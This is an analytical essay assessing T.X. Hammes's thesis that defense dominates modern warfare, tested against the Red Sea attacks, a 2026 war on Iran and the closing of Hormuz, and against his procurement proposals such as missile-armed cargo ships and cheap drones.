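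Their point about the launchers is good, though they admit that bombing the Chinese mainland would risk nuclear escalation. The Ukrainian comparison is weaker, because China would not need to close anything permanently, and a few weeks might be enough to take Taiwan. The simulation is also too favorable to America in places. The Stimson team estimates that eight missile hits would use up a base's stock of repair material, yet the simulated crews never run out. The exact number of days is not very reliable, but it would be rash to plan on using the bases in Japan in the first days of a war.

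A more basic problem with using this as evidence for the defense is that when China craters a runway on Okinawa, China is the attacker and the attack works. Hammes counts the result for the defense because the aircraft on that runway were there to project American power. But Okinawa is Japanese territory, so the Japanese might count it as a success for the offense.

### Carriers and warships

Hammes argues that an enemy can take an aircraft carrier out of a war without sinking it. He cites fires aboard the *Oriskany*, the *Enterprise* and the *Forrestal* in the 1960s, which put the ships out of action for seven weeks to nine months. All three were accidents started by the ships' own flares or rockets. They are a fair guide to the damage a small warhead could do among fueled and armed aircraft, but they can't be used to estimate how often one would get past a carrier's defenses.

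For other warships he uses a historical average of 1.2 cruise-missile hits to put a ship out of action. The number comes from John Schulte's 1994 master's thesis, *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, which Hughes supervised. Schulte, a Navy lieutenant, collected 30 cases of damage from 1967 onward and found that it took an average of 1.8 hits to sink a ship. Most of the ships hit were small, and he warned that his analysis was unreliable for warships above 7,000 tons. American destroyers are bigger than that, and a carrier displaces about 100,000 tons. The Center for Maritime Strategy adds that most of the missiles in his data were designed from the 1950s to the 1970s, and that no two equally matched great-power navies fought each other in the period.

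Schulte also calculated hit rates, which matter more here. Missiles hit 68 percent of the time against ships that could have defended themselves but didn't, and 26 percent of the time against ships that did. The rate against ships that defended themselves rose to 45 percent after 1982, but whenever an alert crew used decoys or jamming, every missile in the salvo missed, a finding Hammes leaves out.

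### What the Houthis did and didn't prove

The US Navy's first long test against such weapons came in the Red Sea. Between October 2023 and March 2025, the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, attacked American warships more than 170 times and merchant ships 145 times. They sank two merchant ships and killed four sailors, but hit no American warship. At Schulte's hit rate of 45 percent, even one missile per attack on a warship would have produced more than 75 hits.

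The Navy can fairly claim that its defenses worked. But zero hits in 170 attacks is compatible with a true hit rate of nearly 2 percent, and a swarm large enough to exhaust a ship's interceptors would hit more often than that.

Hammes estimates that the United States spent about $1 billion protecting ships from the Houthis, or roughly $3 million for each attack on a warship or merchant vessel. Matisek (2026) notes in *Stealth isn't Strategy* that destroyers were firing $2 million interceptors at drones worth a few thousand dollars. Hammes suggests that the Houthis arguably won, since Washington called off its bombing campaign while they kept firing.

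This overstates how badly the naval fighting went. A new frigate costs more than $1 billion by Hammes's own figures, so spending that much to lose no warships looks like a decent trade. His argument about supply is stronger, because factories make interceptors slowly and the Navy would need the same missiles against China. The Houthis can also claim a success that the hit count doesn't include, since many shipping companies chose to sail around Africa.

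### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. They struck 13,000 targets in the first month, according to *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot 2026), and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other leaders. They gained air superiority over large parts of southern and western Iran and sank much of its traditional navy. Among their losses, Matisek lists an F-15E fighter and 24 MQ-9 drones, all shot down by one type of loitering missile, and a damaged F-35. These losses are very light for a campaign of this size. Middle East Eye judged that Iran was weakest at defending its own skies and launch sites.

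This counts against Hammes's claim that the defense dominates in the air, which he repeated in slides he updated after the war began. He could reply that Iran's air defenses were out of date, as he says of Armenia's army in 2020. But Iran had spent decades preparing for this war, and if it doesn't count as a modern defender, few countries do.

Iran did much better against bases. Deptula and Matisek credit strikes on Iran's launch system with cutting its missile and drone attacks by more than 80 percent after four days. Even so, The National (2026) reported in late April that Iran had kept firing at a steady rate, partly because it assembled its missiles deep underground. On March 27, a month into the war, Iranian weapons destroyed an E-3 Sentry, a flying command post, at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. War on the Rocks' *Iran's Asymmetric Counterair Campaign* (2026) reports that they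 also damaged several tankers there, after damaging five earlier that month. So even the reduced attacks hit the aircraft that the campaign could least easily replace.

Talmadge and Karlin (2026) conclude in *The end of the American way of war* that American forward bases and surface ships are no longer safe from attack. Their Brookings article reports that Iran hit more than 200 targets in seven countries, killing seven American service members and injuring over 400. The United States moved carriers, stealth fighters and tankers back to Israel, Jordan and the Arabian Sea. Buckby (2026) reported in *Iran Just Pulled Off a Strategic Master Stroke* that by September the Pentagon was considering whether its damaged Gulf bases were worth rebuilding. The attacks on bases raised the cost of the campaign but did not stop it, since American aircraft kept bombing Iran throughout.

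Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz on March 4. The strait is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest and 90 long. Viscovich points out in *The Iran War Highlights New Realities and Changing Paradigms* that ships face attack across an arc of about 130 degrees for the whole passage. Within days, crude oil shipments out of the Gulf fell 95 percent and liquefied gas shipments fell 99 percent, according to the Modern War Institute's *The Hidden Systems of Modern War*.

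American warships shot down nearly everything that Iran fired from the coast. But James Jackson wrote in CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* that the strait was still closed in late June because most of the mobile missiles, drones and fast boats along the shore had survived. Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco explain in Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) that a drone from the Iranian coast can reach a tanker in minutes, so the United States would have needed aircraft close by at all times, and Iran had pushed them back. Insurance for the passage effectively collapsed, and hundreds of ships were stuck in the Gulf. Grieco also led the air-base simulation, so this article doesn't independently confirm its findings, but the closure itself is not in dispute.

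Hammes deserves credit for naming Hormuz in 2021, and a prewar version of his slides listed chokepoints that a "land-based blockade" could close. Others had long worried about Hormuz, but the reasons he gave in 2021 fit what happened. Launchers ashore can hide, and in a narrow strait even cheap, short-range weapons can reach the ships. However, the United States chose not to force the strait open. Talmadge and Karlin take that choice as a sign that operating there now costs more than it did, which is a weaker claim than saying it can't be done. Fighting over the strait resumed in July. Azizi (2026), in *Why Iran Cannot Fight a Forever War*, counted four American soldiers killed and 142 wounded by the end of that month.

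The war also used up interceptors quickly. Matisek reports that defenders fired 12 at Iranian missiles and still missed, and that they fired eight Patriots at one Shahed, Iran's slow attack drone. Boot puts the price of a Shahed at about $35,000. Hammes gives $3.4 million for each of the newest Patriot missiles, so eight would cost about $27 million, nearly 800 times as much as the drone. These are presumably the worst cases. But Matisek expects the stockpile of advanced munitions to take years to replace, and Hammes's most direct comment on the war, in his slides, is that it "has consumed years of production".

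### Does cheap strike favor the attacker?

Matisek looks at the same weapons as Hammes and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks they have made attack cheap and overwhelming, and defense ruinously expensive. Hammes's own definition, which is based on the resources each side needs, seems to support Matisek. By that measure, the Houthis and the crews who launched the Shaheds had offense dominance. Attackers also gain from striking first, since a runway strike works best while the aircraft are still parked.

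Hammes partly answers the cost problem by pointing out that defenders no longer have to use Patriots against drones. Ukraine's Sting, a small drone that hunts other drones, costs $2,500. In his 2026 slides, Hammes credits it with 33,000 kills in March. A Sting costs less than a Shahed, so the defender now has the price advantage, but a Sting can't stop a ballistic missile.

Hammes's main answer is that attackers have to come into the open only if they want to take territory, not if they merely want to strike. Iran fits this well, because the United States and Israel hit 13,000 targets without taking the Iranian coast, and the weapons along that coast kept the strait closed. He thinks long-range strikes between Russia and Ukraine have likewise extended attrition deep into both countries without a quick result for either.

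This is enough to defend a claim about conquest, but Hammes claims more. Governments often want something other than land. Iran wanted to make the war too expensive for Washington to continue, and it made considerable progress toward that goal without occupying any territory. Strikes can also make a later conquest easier. The Stimson Center team worries that a month without American tankers could tempt Beijing to seize Taiwan. Hammes could reply that the invasion fleet would still have to cross open water in front of Taiwan's shore missiles, which is close to the ideal case for his theory. But enough of those missiles would have to survive China's first salvo.

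The objection most weakens his hope that a dominant defense will make war less likely. A government that fears losing its airfields in the first hour has a strong reason to strike first, even if it would gain only a temporary advantage and conquest would remain difficult.

"Denial" is a better word than "defense" for much of this evidence. Air Force Times' *The Strait of Hormuz offers a lesson in air denial* (2026) describes air denial as keeping the sky too dangerous for an enemy without controlling it, which is much easier than winning air superiority. Similarly, at sea, Iran stopped most of the Gulf's exports while the US Navy blockaded Iran's, and neither could protect its own side's trade.

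### Who can deny access far from home?

Paul van Hooft, a strategy scholar with a chapter in the same 2024 book as Hammes's, thinks enthusiasts for denial expect too much of it. *Beyond Ukraine*, Phillips's (2024) review of the book, summarizes his argument that only a few great powers can keep others from getting resources or moving forces outside their home territories. Cheap drones may let a small country guard its own coast, but they don't give it the satellites, fleets and bases it would need to interfere with anyone a thousand miles away.

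The war on Iran supports van Hooft's argument about geography. Iran could close a strait on its own coast, but it couldn't drive the US Navy from the Arabian Sea or break the American blockade. Hammes's concession about fights far from shore also supports the argument. But van Hooft's argument falls short on the consequences. Before the war, a fifth of the world's oil passed through Hormuz, so a country with only local reach could do worldwide damage. Few countries sit beside a strait like that, however, and the rest would gain much less from the same weapons.

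### Space, cyber and the electromagnetic spectrum

Hammes has become more cautious about the other domains of warfare. In 2021 he leaned toward thinking the defense had the advantage in space, because an attacker would have to destroy many small satellites instead of a few large ones. He made an exception for GPS, whose timing signals banks and phone networks depend on. In the electromagnetic spectrum, which covers radio, radar and jamming, he thought defenders on land might well have the advantage, since they can communicate over fiber-optic cable and power their jammers from the national grid. He found experts divided on cyberattacks, but doubted that attackers had the advantage many officials assumed. The Stuxnet attack reportedly damaged about 20 percent of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran's production rose during the same period.

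| Domain | Hammes in 2021 | Hammes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sea | Shore weapons dominate near land, attackers regain the edge far out | Mixed |
| Space | Advantage to the defense | Contested |
| Electromagnetic spectrum | Land-based defenders may have the edge | Contested |
| Cyber | Experts disagree, offense probably overrated | Uncertain |

The change is smaller than it looks in the table. "Mixed" fairly summarizes what Hammes already thought about the sea, and even in 2021 he asked only that the United States keep the ability to contest space, cyberspace and the spectrum. He gave the same verdicts in slides that predate the war on Iran, so the war was not the reason for the change.

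## What Hammes would have the United States buy, and the objections

Hammes thinks a stronger defense is good for the United States, even though it endangers the ships, aircraft and bases that American forces rely on. He argued in 2021 that China and Russia have to cross borders and seize territory to dominate their regions, while the United States and its allies only have to stop them. American forces are built to attack far from home, but their political purpose in both regions is defensive, so he would buy weapons suited to defense.

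This reasoning holds only until the attacker has taken what it wants. If Russia overran part of Estonia in a few days, its troops would dig in, and NATO would have to attack them while facing the kind of weapons that were supposed to protect it. Hammes's plans therefore depend on having the defenses in place before a war starts.

### Plans for Asia and Europe

China has spent years building anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the use of missiles, mines, drones and sensors to keep an enemy out of a region. Hammes would have the allies do the same to China from the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Cruise missiles, drones and smart mines there would keep Chinese warships and merchant ships from reaching the Pacific and close the East and South China seas to Chinese trade. Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore could make many of the weapons themselves.

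Hammes expects this to deter Beijing because Chinese strategists fear losing access to world trade, dislike uncertainty in their plans, and worry about unrest at home during a long war. But the governments that host the launchers would have to approve their use, perhaps against merchant ships, and would then face Chinese retaliation. Because the plan depends on several allies making that choice quickly, it is less certain to work than one would expect from the missiles' ranges alone.

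In Europe, NATO's main problem is time. It lacks the money and the will to keep enough tanks near Russia's border, and it can't bring them from farther west before Russia mobilizes. Hammes proposes thick belts of short-range drones, loitering munitions, cruise missiles, mines and improvised bombs, which local forces could have ready before Russia could assemble an invasion.

David Johnson, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, agreed with Hammes in *Ending the Ideology of the Offense, Part II* (2022) and argued that the defense also dominates at the operational level. He complained that none of the military's new warfighting concepts emphasized defense and that the United States was not building its own A2/AD system. His plan still has American forces counterattack after halting the enemy, but only to recover the lost ground, as they did in 1991 when they drove Iraq out of Kuwait. If Hammes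 is right about the defense, that counterattack would be the hardest part of the war, because the enemy would then be defending.

### Moving early and digging in

In *Joint Warfighting Concept 2034-2044*, a paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, Hammes and retired rear admiral Mark Montgomery (2024) propose a way to take the offensive without attacking prepared positions. American forces would move early at the operational level, so that the enemy would have to attack them at the tactical level.

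Their example is Guadalcanal, the Pacific island where US Marines landed in 1942. The Marines got ashore quickly, dug in and made the Japanese come to them. Japanese reinforcements had to get past American ships and aircraft first, and lost so many men on the way that they never gained superiority on the island. The Americans did this even though their naval and air forces were then less well trained and equipped than Japan's.

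Hammes and Montgomery apply the same idea in their plan for a long war with China. Cutting off Chinese trade would be an offensive strategy, but the forces guarding the chokepoints could mostly fight on the defensive. About 90 percent of China's trade goes by sea, and trade equals 38 percent of its economy. They cite a RAND estimate that a long war might shrink that economy by 25 to 35 percent. They don't expect an oil cutoff to be decisive, because oil supplies less than 18 percent of China's energy and China has more than three months of reserves.

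They expect a long war because wars between healthy great powers since 1750 have usually lasted for years. They treat short wars, such as the Franco-Prussian War, as exceptions in which a rising power smashed a collapsing one, though it is much easier to see that a power was collapsing after it has lost.

Guadalcanal illustrates this well, but it worked because Japan was willing to accept heavy losses to get the island back. China could bypass an American garrison or bombard it from the mainland. Moving early also requires warning, transport and the host country's permission, and it could look to Beijing like the start of an attack. On the blockade, Hammes and Montgomery say that sea control includes clearing straits that an enemy dominates, and that this doesn't require high-end warships. But the United States had plenty of high-end warships near Hormuz in 2026 and still chose not to force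 the strait.

### Weapons before platforms

In his 2025 Stimson paper, Hammes used the theory to recommend what the United States should buy. Militaries once needed expensive ships and aircraft to carry munitions close to their targets, because most munitions were short-range and unguided. A modern cruise missile can fly hundreds of miles on its own, and a truck can launch it. He would therefore spend on the weapons first and use whatever is cheap and available to carry them.

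He also argues that more money would not solve the problem, because factories can't build the current platforms fast enough. Lockheed Martin had built at most 13 F-35s a month, shared among 20 air arms, and the Air Force expected only seven B-21 bombers a year. By contrast, the defense company Anduril designed its Barracuda cruise missiles for assembly with ten or fewer tools.

Hammes wants to put missiles, drones, sensors and command posts into standard shipping containers, which trucks, trains, ships and cargo aircraft already carry. A containerized weapon looks like ordinary cargo until it prepares to fire, and it can launch within 15 minutes after the container is opened. Russia offered such a missile system for sale in 2010. The United States has the Mk 70, a container-sized launcher with four missile cells. The Navy has fired it from a warship, and the Army uses it on land.

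Hammes would have the United States buy used cargo ships and turn them into "missile merchants". He would also have it stop building Ford-class aircraft carriers after the fourth and spend the savings on munitions. The Navy would still have ten carriers through 2038 and four through 2072.

In his 2026 slides, Hammes recommends a "high-low mix", in which the military slows or stops buying existing platforms but spends more on keeping the ones it has in working order. This is milder than his warning that the current force is likely to fail, since he doesn't propose retiring today's ships and aircraft at once.

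### Do the numbers add up?

Hammes prices a five-year-old cargo ship, of the largest size that fits the original Panama Canal locks, at $40 million. Conversion adds $10 million and 40 Tomahawk missiles add $80 million, for a total of $130 million. Eight of these ships would cost $1.04 billion, about the price he gives for one Constellation-class frigate. Each ship could instead carry 80 Barracuda-500s. His slides now price these at $220,000 each, or $17.6 million for 80, which would lower the total per ship to $67.6 million.

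The frigate's price doesn't normally include its missiles either, so the comparison favors the frigate. But a frigate can hunt submarines and defend itself, and the cargo ship would need help with both. Hammes points out that radars and command posts also come in containers, and that containers full of dirt or foam would serve as armor. It's not clear that $10 million would pay for all of these additions.

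Hammes's best argument for the merchant ships is that a hit on one would disable fewer missiles than a hit on a destroyer. He and Montgomery note that one or two hits on a destroyer can disable all the unfired missiles in its 96 cells. An enemy who hit one missile merchant would disable 40 missiles and leave 280 on the other seven ships.

The aircraft comparison is weaker because it sets the F-35's lifetime cost against only the purchase price of the Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet made by Kratos. Hammes divides the F-35 program's lifetime cost of $2.1 trillion by 2,456 aircraft to get $855 million each, then asks how many Valkyries that would buy.

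| What one F-35A would buy | F-35A cost used | Price per Valkyrie | Valkyries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammes in 2025 | $855 million, lifetime | $5 million, the top of his range | 170 |
| Hammes in 2026 | $855 million, lifetime | $3 million on the slide | 700 |
| The 2026 figure recalculated | $855 million, lifetime | $3 million | 285 |
| Purchase price against purchase price | $110 million | $3 million | 37 |

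The 2026 figure of 700 would require a price of about $1.2 million, so it looks like a mistake. The last row is the fairest, since a Valkyrie also needs fuel, repairs and people to look after it. Thirty-seven long-range drones for one fighter is still an impressive ratio, and Hammes would have done better to use it. (The F-35A price is from 2020, so the ratio today may be somewhat higher.)

Hammes also says that the $110 million would buy 110 cruise missiles with ranges over 1,000 miles. But an F-35, unlike a missile, can be reused, and may fly for decades. If it delivered two weapons per flight, a number chosen here for illustration, it would deliver as many weapons as the 110 missiles after 55 flights, not counting the cost of its fuel, repairs and bombs. In the first week of a war with China, with missiles hitting the runways, many F-35s might never reach 55 flights. Against an enemy with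 weak air defenses, they would easily exceed that number.

The case for replacing aircraft with missiles is weaker in a long war, which Hammes expects. Hitting each of the 13,000 targets from the first month of the war on Iran with one $1 million missile would have cost $13 billion. Barracuda-500s would have cost less than $3 billion, if they had the range and a large enough warhead, but Hammes's slides give a production rate of 100 a month for 2026. At that rate, 13,000 would take almost 11 years to build. Cheap missiles can replace aircraft in a long war only if production grows enormously. Hammes thinks it can, because the designs are simple, but American factories have not yet increased production that much.

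### Giving up the means of attack

Biddle warned in 2022 against redesigning armies on the assumption that technology has made offensive maneuver impossible. He argued that armies face weak opponents often enough that they should be ready to break through them. The gradual transition partly addresses this concern, since the United States would keep its tanks and aircraft for years. It helps less over time, because a country that stops buying tanks also loses the factories and skills to make them.

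Hoffman agreed with Hammes about what to buy. He wanted more munitions, drones and mobile air defenses, and calculated that the price of one modern tank would cover ten anti-tank launchers and 100 missiles. He opposed buying more heavy armor but thought cuts to the Army's existing armor were unwarranted. Hammes now takes a similar position and would slow or stop new purchases while maintaining the old equipment.

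The Marine Corps went further. Under a plan called Force Design 2030, General David Berger, then its commandant, gave up all of the Corps's tanks and much of its artillery to concentrate on light units with missiles and drones. Retired Marine generals publicly attacked the plan. Hammes backed Berger, telling the columnist Max Boot in the first months of the war in Ukraine that "Ukraine vindicates the commandant". (Berger later led a commission that proposed moving up to 15 percent of the defense budget from older systems to new technology, a shift Hammes also supports.)

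The war was better evidence for some parts of the plan than for others. Boot (2022), in *Russia learns the perils of aggression in an age of defensive dominance*, noted that Ukraine sank the cruiser *Moskva* with missiles fired from land. Berger wanted Marines to be able to do much the same to Chinese ships. But Boot also noted that Ukraine was desperate for more tanks. Ukraine could supply its coastal batteries by road, whereas Marines on a Pacific island would depend on ships and aircraft, which Hammes himself expects to become easier to hit.

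### Weapons disguised as cargo

Hammes blames the Navy's slow adoption of container missiles partly on doubts about whether arming merchant ships is legal. He replies that any state may convert a merchant ship into a warship if the ship carries the proper external markings, a commissioned officer commands it, and the crew is under military discipline. He takes these conditions from *China's Container Missile Deployments Could Violate the Law of Naval Warfare*, an article by Raul Pedrozo of the Naval War College.

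The reply shows that the Navy can have missile merchants, but they would lose much of their disguise. The markings that make the ship a lawful warship also help an enemy pick it out from the traffic around it. An enemy might still not know which containers held missiles, but it wouldn't need to know that to sink the ship.

Civilian crews would face more danger even if the Navy marked every armed ship. Hammes notes that China owns over 9,000 large merchant vessels and could turn any of them into a warship. Once both sides use container missiles, captains have a reason to treat every approaching container ship as a threat. The problem is at least as bad on land, where Hammes suggests hiding launchers in garages and warehouses across the Pacific islands. His legal argument covers only ships. People living near a hidden launcher would be in danger even if they didn't know it was there.

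Hammes values hidden launchers because an enemy who can't find them can't destroy them in a first strike, and so has less to gain by shooting first. But they also make surprise attacks easier, which could make a crisis more dangerous. In one of his scenarios, a container ship in the Gulf of Mexico fires cruise missiles at American bombers on their home bases. A president who feared such an attack might send the bombers out early or order the Navy to stop every suspicious ship near the coast.

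The worst combination is hidden missiles on both sides and large, fixed bases for them to hit, because each side can then gain by firing first and can't tell whether the other is about to. Hammes's proposals would eventually reduce this danger by moving forces off the big bases. But his gradual transition would leave American aircraft on those bases for decades while the number of hidden missiles grew, and his own warning about faith in striking first would apply to his plan during that time.

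### What the Pentagon is buying

Hammes concedes that the new weapons will cost more than their makers now promise, and he worries about how the Pentagon's purchasing system will affect them. The early evidence on small drones is fairly encouraging. The Drone Dominance program buys one-way attack drones after competitions called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the companies' drones. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that only 24 percent of the drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10 kilometers. In the second, held in late summer 2026, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers. Officials said the new drones were also cheaper.

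The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first round and planned to buy about 60,000 after the second. Its goal is more than 200,000 by 2027. Deliveries started slowly. In June, Edwards (2026) reported in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* that the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more.

The Cipher Brief's *America Is Fighting the Wrong Drone War* puts the program's budget at $1 billion, or about $5,000 for each of the 200,000 drones planned. That is cheap by Pentagon standards, but at least five times the price Hammes's slides give for a homemade Ukrainian drone. The war in Ukraine uses over 10 million drones a year, and at that rate the 200,000 would last about a week.

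LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed, is the clearest success for Hammes's approach. It costs about $35,000, and an Arizona startup got it into service in roughly seven months. The first squadron went to the Middle East in December 2025 (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). In November 2026 the robotics company Machina won a $9 million contract to show that robots can build the drone near the front (Altman, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, 2026). But LUCAS flies only 700 kilometers, about a third as far as China's version of the Shahed, and Hammes considers range one of the main reasons that old weapons lose to new ones.

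The Pentagon delivered over 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to its Middle East command in 2026. The package, which also included more than 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, cost about $782 million, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The Pentagon said such weapons were turning the cost of fighting firmly in America's favor. Delivery numbers can't show that. Also, 1,300 attack drones is fewer than Russia has launched in two nights of heavy attacks.

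These purchases don't mean Washington has accepted the defensive strategy. LUCAS first saw combat on February 28, 2026, in the opening strikes on Iran (Simkins, 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*). That use resembles the swarming attacks Hammes recommended in 2014 more than the belts and island defenses he has proposed since.

The Navy has changed less. It canceled the Constellation frigate program in November 2025, the same month that Hammes's Stimson paper used the frigate as its example of waste. Wirtz, in *The Surface Navy in an AI World*, explains that each ship's price had begun to approach a destroyer's. The Navy dropped four of the six frigates it had ordered, and a Wisconsin shipyard is still building the other two.

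Hammes had hoped the money would go to uncrewed vessels and container missiles. The Navy instead plans to buy 79 of another frigate, the FF(X), by 2056. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), summarizing a November report by the Congressional Budget Office, gives an average price of $1.5 billion for the first version. That version will have no vertical launch cells and little defense against aircraft, and will carry either 12 anti-ship missiles or, in a small step toward Hammes's idea, two shipping containers. Trevithick (2026) reports in *The Three Foreign Frigates Being Studied For Possible U.S. Navy Service* that officials are also studying Japanese, South Korean and Turkish designs. At Hammes's prices, the money for one FF(X) would buy 11 missile merchants carrying a total of 440 Tomahawks.
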